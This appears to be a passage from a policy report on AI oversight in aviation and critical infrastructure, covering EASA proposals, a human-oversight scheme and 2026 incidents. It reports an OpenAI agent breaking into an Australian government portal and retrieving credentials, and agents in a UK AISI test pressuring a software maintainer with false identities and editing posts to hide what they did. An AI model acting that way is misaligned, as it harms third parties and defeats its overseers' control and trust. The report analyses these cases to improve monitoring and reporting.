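By September 2026, EASA had issued guidance and proposals on AI but no final rules. Much as with rail, the AI Act's requirements reach aviation through the sector's own law. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, on subjects ranging from air traffic controllers' licences to drones.

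EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency's website describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal sets technology-neutral requirements to address problems such as transparency and human oversight. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

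The consultation was due to last three months. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA did not include it in the list of recent work it prepared for the September conference.

In June 2026 the agency released a draft of its next concept paper, the last under its current plan (EASA, 2026), with comments open until 12 August. The draft explores level 3 for the first time and covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also covers further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA's guidance is therefore more mature for systems that leave a person accountable than for the kind of autonomy that robotaxis already have on public roads.

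### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen propose a scheme for AI-controlled machines in all kinds of infrastructure. It adds a fourth mode, "human-in-command", to full automation, supervision and approval. In this mode, the AI works within goals and limits that people have set. The choice of mode depends mainly on how complex the task is, how risky it is and how serious an error would be, but also on response time and the operator's mental workload.

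The authors then match the modes to sectors:

| Sector | Routine work | High-consequence decisions and crises |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Supervision or approval | Human-in-command in large outages |
| Transport | Supervision | Approval or human-in-command |
| Water and digital infrastructure | Supervision of inspections | Approval where safety or continuity of service is at stake |
| Health | Approval | Human-in-command for strategic and ethically sensitive decisions |

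EASA assigns an application a level, whereas Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to switch between modes or use several at once. Their description fits Waymo's service well, since its cars drive under supervision and ask for approval in certain cases. They argue for their proposal from standards, law and crisis research, but did not test it on a working system. The San Francisco outage is therefore a useful check, though it is only a single case.

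The outage exposes a weakness in the transport row, which moves from supervision to approval in an emergency. A citywide emergency produces the most requests for approval just when staff have the least time to answer them. Waymo's cars followed roughly this pattern, and it contributed to the jam. Approval suits an emergency that involves one car, such as a collision, much better than one that involves 800.

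Human-in-command fits the larger emergency better. When Waymo suspended its service, one decision covered the whole fleet, and nobody had to approve each car's next move. Marking a blackout region works similarly if a person makes that decision.

The paper does list human-in-command alongside approval for transport emergencies, and it includes response time and mental workload among the criteria for choosing. An operator who applied those criteria carefully might have avoided Waymo's mistake. But the paper gives no rule for choosing between the two modes, and it doesn't specify how many requests should trigger a switch or who should make it. If the cars in Wuhan could not respond to commands, none of the four modes would have freed them.

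A company could test the proposal in a simulator by replaying the requests of 20 December under approval, supervision and human-in-command, with the actual number of staff on duty. It would then compare how many cars block the road and how many cross a junction dangerously in each case.

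## Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

San Francisco's robotaxis stopped because they were waiting for permission, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered part of an Australian government website without authority. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. It is not a power grid or a payment system, but the public record of the case is unusually full. A parliamentary committee questioned the company, and a minister later tabled almost 100 pages of official emails and messages.

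### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement of 28 September, reports that the model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. When the model had difficulty finding them, it gained non-public access to the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

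OpenAI's only boundary was its expectation that the model would keep to public sources. Its network let the agent reach live websites, and the portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, did not keep the agent out.

OpenAI's agents also visited three other Australian sites. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to bypass the access controls, and retrieved data that appears to have been public. At Victoria's health department, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to make accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, they obtained credentials from a public mapping tool, and the system returned internal settings and logs.

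What the agents obtained depended heavily on which requests each site accepted. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get non-public data from the institute and then turned to the Medicare portal, a weaker site. Infrastructure operators have to enforce access limits on other organisations' agents as well as their own.

### Who could have noticed earlier

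The timeline below uses Australian Eastern Standard Time and comes from the tabled documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00–05:00 | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September, 18:00 | The agency takes the portal offline |
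| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI was best placed to notice the agent's activity in June because the agent was running on its systems. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review, which implies that the monitoring in June did neither.

Services Australia could also have noticed the breach. Its staff checked OpenAI's account against the portal's logs in September, so the agency had at least some record of what the agent did. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Neither organisation had an alert that led anyone to read its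 records at the time.

### Why the government waited 83 days

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and the notification to 10 September. The interval was about 83 days rather than 84, because the first date is in American time and the second in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it.

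The first delay occurred because there was no working alert. OpenAI began to search its billions of old training and evaluation runs only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI chose the second delay because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, Kwon told the committee. He also said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that both decisions were mistakes.

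Some checking before reporting is reasonable, since a developer that reported every odd web request would send agencies too many false alarms. But OpenAI's report was inaccurate even after a month of checking. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Before that statement, officials had repeated the assurance in a briefing for their minister and called the incident "low impact". An early, partial notice followed by corrections, as the EU's NIS2 directive requires for significant incidents, would have served the government better.

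The email also went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and began validating the report after the weekend. The portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI sent the warning. Like the Optus customers who could not reach the emergency number, OpenAI had contacted the right organisation but not someone who could act quickly.

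HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. The meeting may have been a more direct opportunity to raise the breach, but the article does not report whether Altman knew about it by then.

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty like the one in NIS2 would not have led to notification, because it falls on the organisation whose systems are affected, and Services Australia did not know about the breach. Since OpenAI did know, a useful duty would have to cover developers as well.

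### What OpenAI and Australia changed

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, where its models now see stored copies of web pages. This limits agents much more firmly than an expectation does, because an agent can't break into a live site it has no connection to. The company also paused training and evaluating its most capable models with tools until it is confident in additional safeguards.

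Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training tests in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. According to KBC, this enabled the company to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, which is far better than 83 days. But if that intrusion happened after OpenAI introduced the network restrictions, the restrictions still had a gap.

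Finding older incidents is expensive when nobody monitored the records at the time. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites.

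On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" such reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has nevertheless promised a law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. A new regulator could then penalise companies that fail to notify the government rapidly, but the government has not yet announced the deadline for doing so.

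Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has not released the full review. Marles said the review shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". That claim is hard to reconcile with a breach that the agency might never have found on its own, and outsiders cannot check it without reading the review.

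### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The agents in a British test also went beyond their task, but staff stopped them much sooner. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In August it disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

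In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left material online that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive to measure the most that the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

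The evaluators intended the agents to attack only the simulated network, but the agents' instructions didn't state this limit and the network's settings didn't enforce it. A separate barrier isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to get past it, so the test provides little evidence of its strength.

The best enforcement came from the project's maintainer, who was outside AISI, had to approve any new code and refused the malicious contribution. The approval requirement worked partly because the maintainer, unlike an engineer approving their own agent's work, had no stake in the agent finishing its task. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

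AISI's records were good enough for staff to reconstruct events and catalogue each action, using automated scanning and expert reading of the transcripts. When people challenged one agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, which is another reason to keep records where an agent can't change them. AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

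On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began its review within minutes, and staff had stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring.

### Why the rate does not transfer

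Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that average conceals large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The headline figure depends on the mix of models AISI used. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, it might have been 21%.

The runs cannot be treated as independent trials. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind. Counting actions is even less informative than counting runs, since a single plan can produce many actions.

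The task was also unlike ordinary work in a bank or power company. AISI asked the agents to break into something, and in several runs an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. Some agents, however, overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. If a bank asked an agent to match invoices with payments, with the usual filters on and no route to the open internet, nearly every condition that might affect the result would be different.

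AISI's test gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk in a control room. A grid company that applied the 8% to an agent handling 200 tasks a day would expect about 16 unsanctioned actions daily, but the test provides no basis for that figure. The true number could be far lower because of the company's controls. A single action could do more harm, however, because the company's agent might hold valid credentials for real equipment, which AISI's agents did not. The company would need to test its own agent with the same model, tools, permissions and instructions that it will have at work.

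The result matters even though the conditions were artificial. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether developers' accounts of agents "going rogue" were publicity stunts. There is less reason to suspect that here, because AISI doesn't sell models and the disclosure exposed its own mistakes. The test shows that agents can behave this way without anyone asking them to, which supports the Five Eyes agencies' advice to expect agents to behave unexpectedly.

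AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, as it had already done for its other evaluations. It will require staff to justify internet access each time, monitor runs in real time and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It is also auditing past evaluations and plans an independent review with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. With these changes, AISI will mostly rely on the network to enforce limits that its evaluators had expected agents to follow, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

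### Agents already at work in infrastructure

The Medicare breach and the AISI incident both began in training or testing. Neither involved a power company, bank or transport operator losing control of an agent it had deployed. AISI reported no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In its annual report in October, the Australian Signals Directorate named the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing as a new threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But the report's warning about critical infrastructure concerned state-sponsored hackers.

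Other incidents come closer in some respects, but none is a confirmed case of an operator's own agent exceeding its authority and disrupting energy, finance or transport. Amazon disputes that its Kiro agent caused the December interruption, which in any case affected a cloud billing tool. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan were confirmed disruptions of transport by companies' own systems, but the San Francisco cars were following a rule that required them to ask for help, and the Wuhan police blamed a system failure.

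That is somewhat reassuring, but public reports are a weak guide to how often agents exceed their authority. Even the company whose agent committed the Medicare breach didn't know about it for almost two months. Operators might record a similar act as an engineer's mistake if the agent used the engineer's account, and they might have no duty to report a dangerous command that their safeguards blocked.
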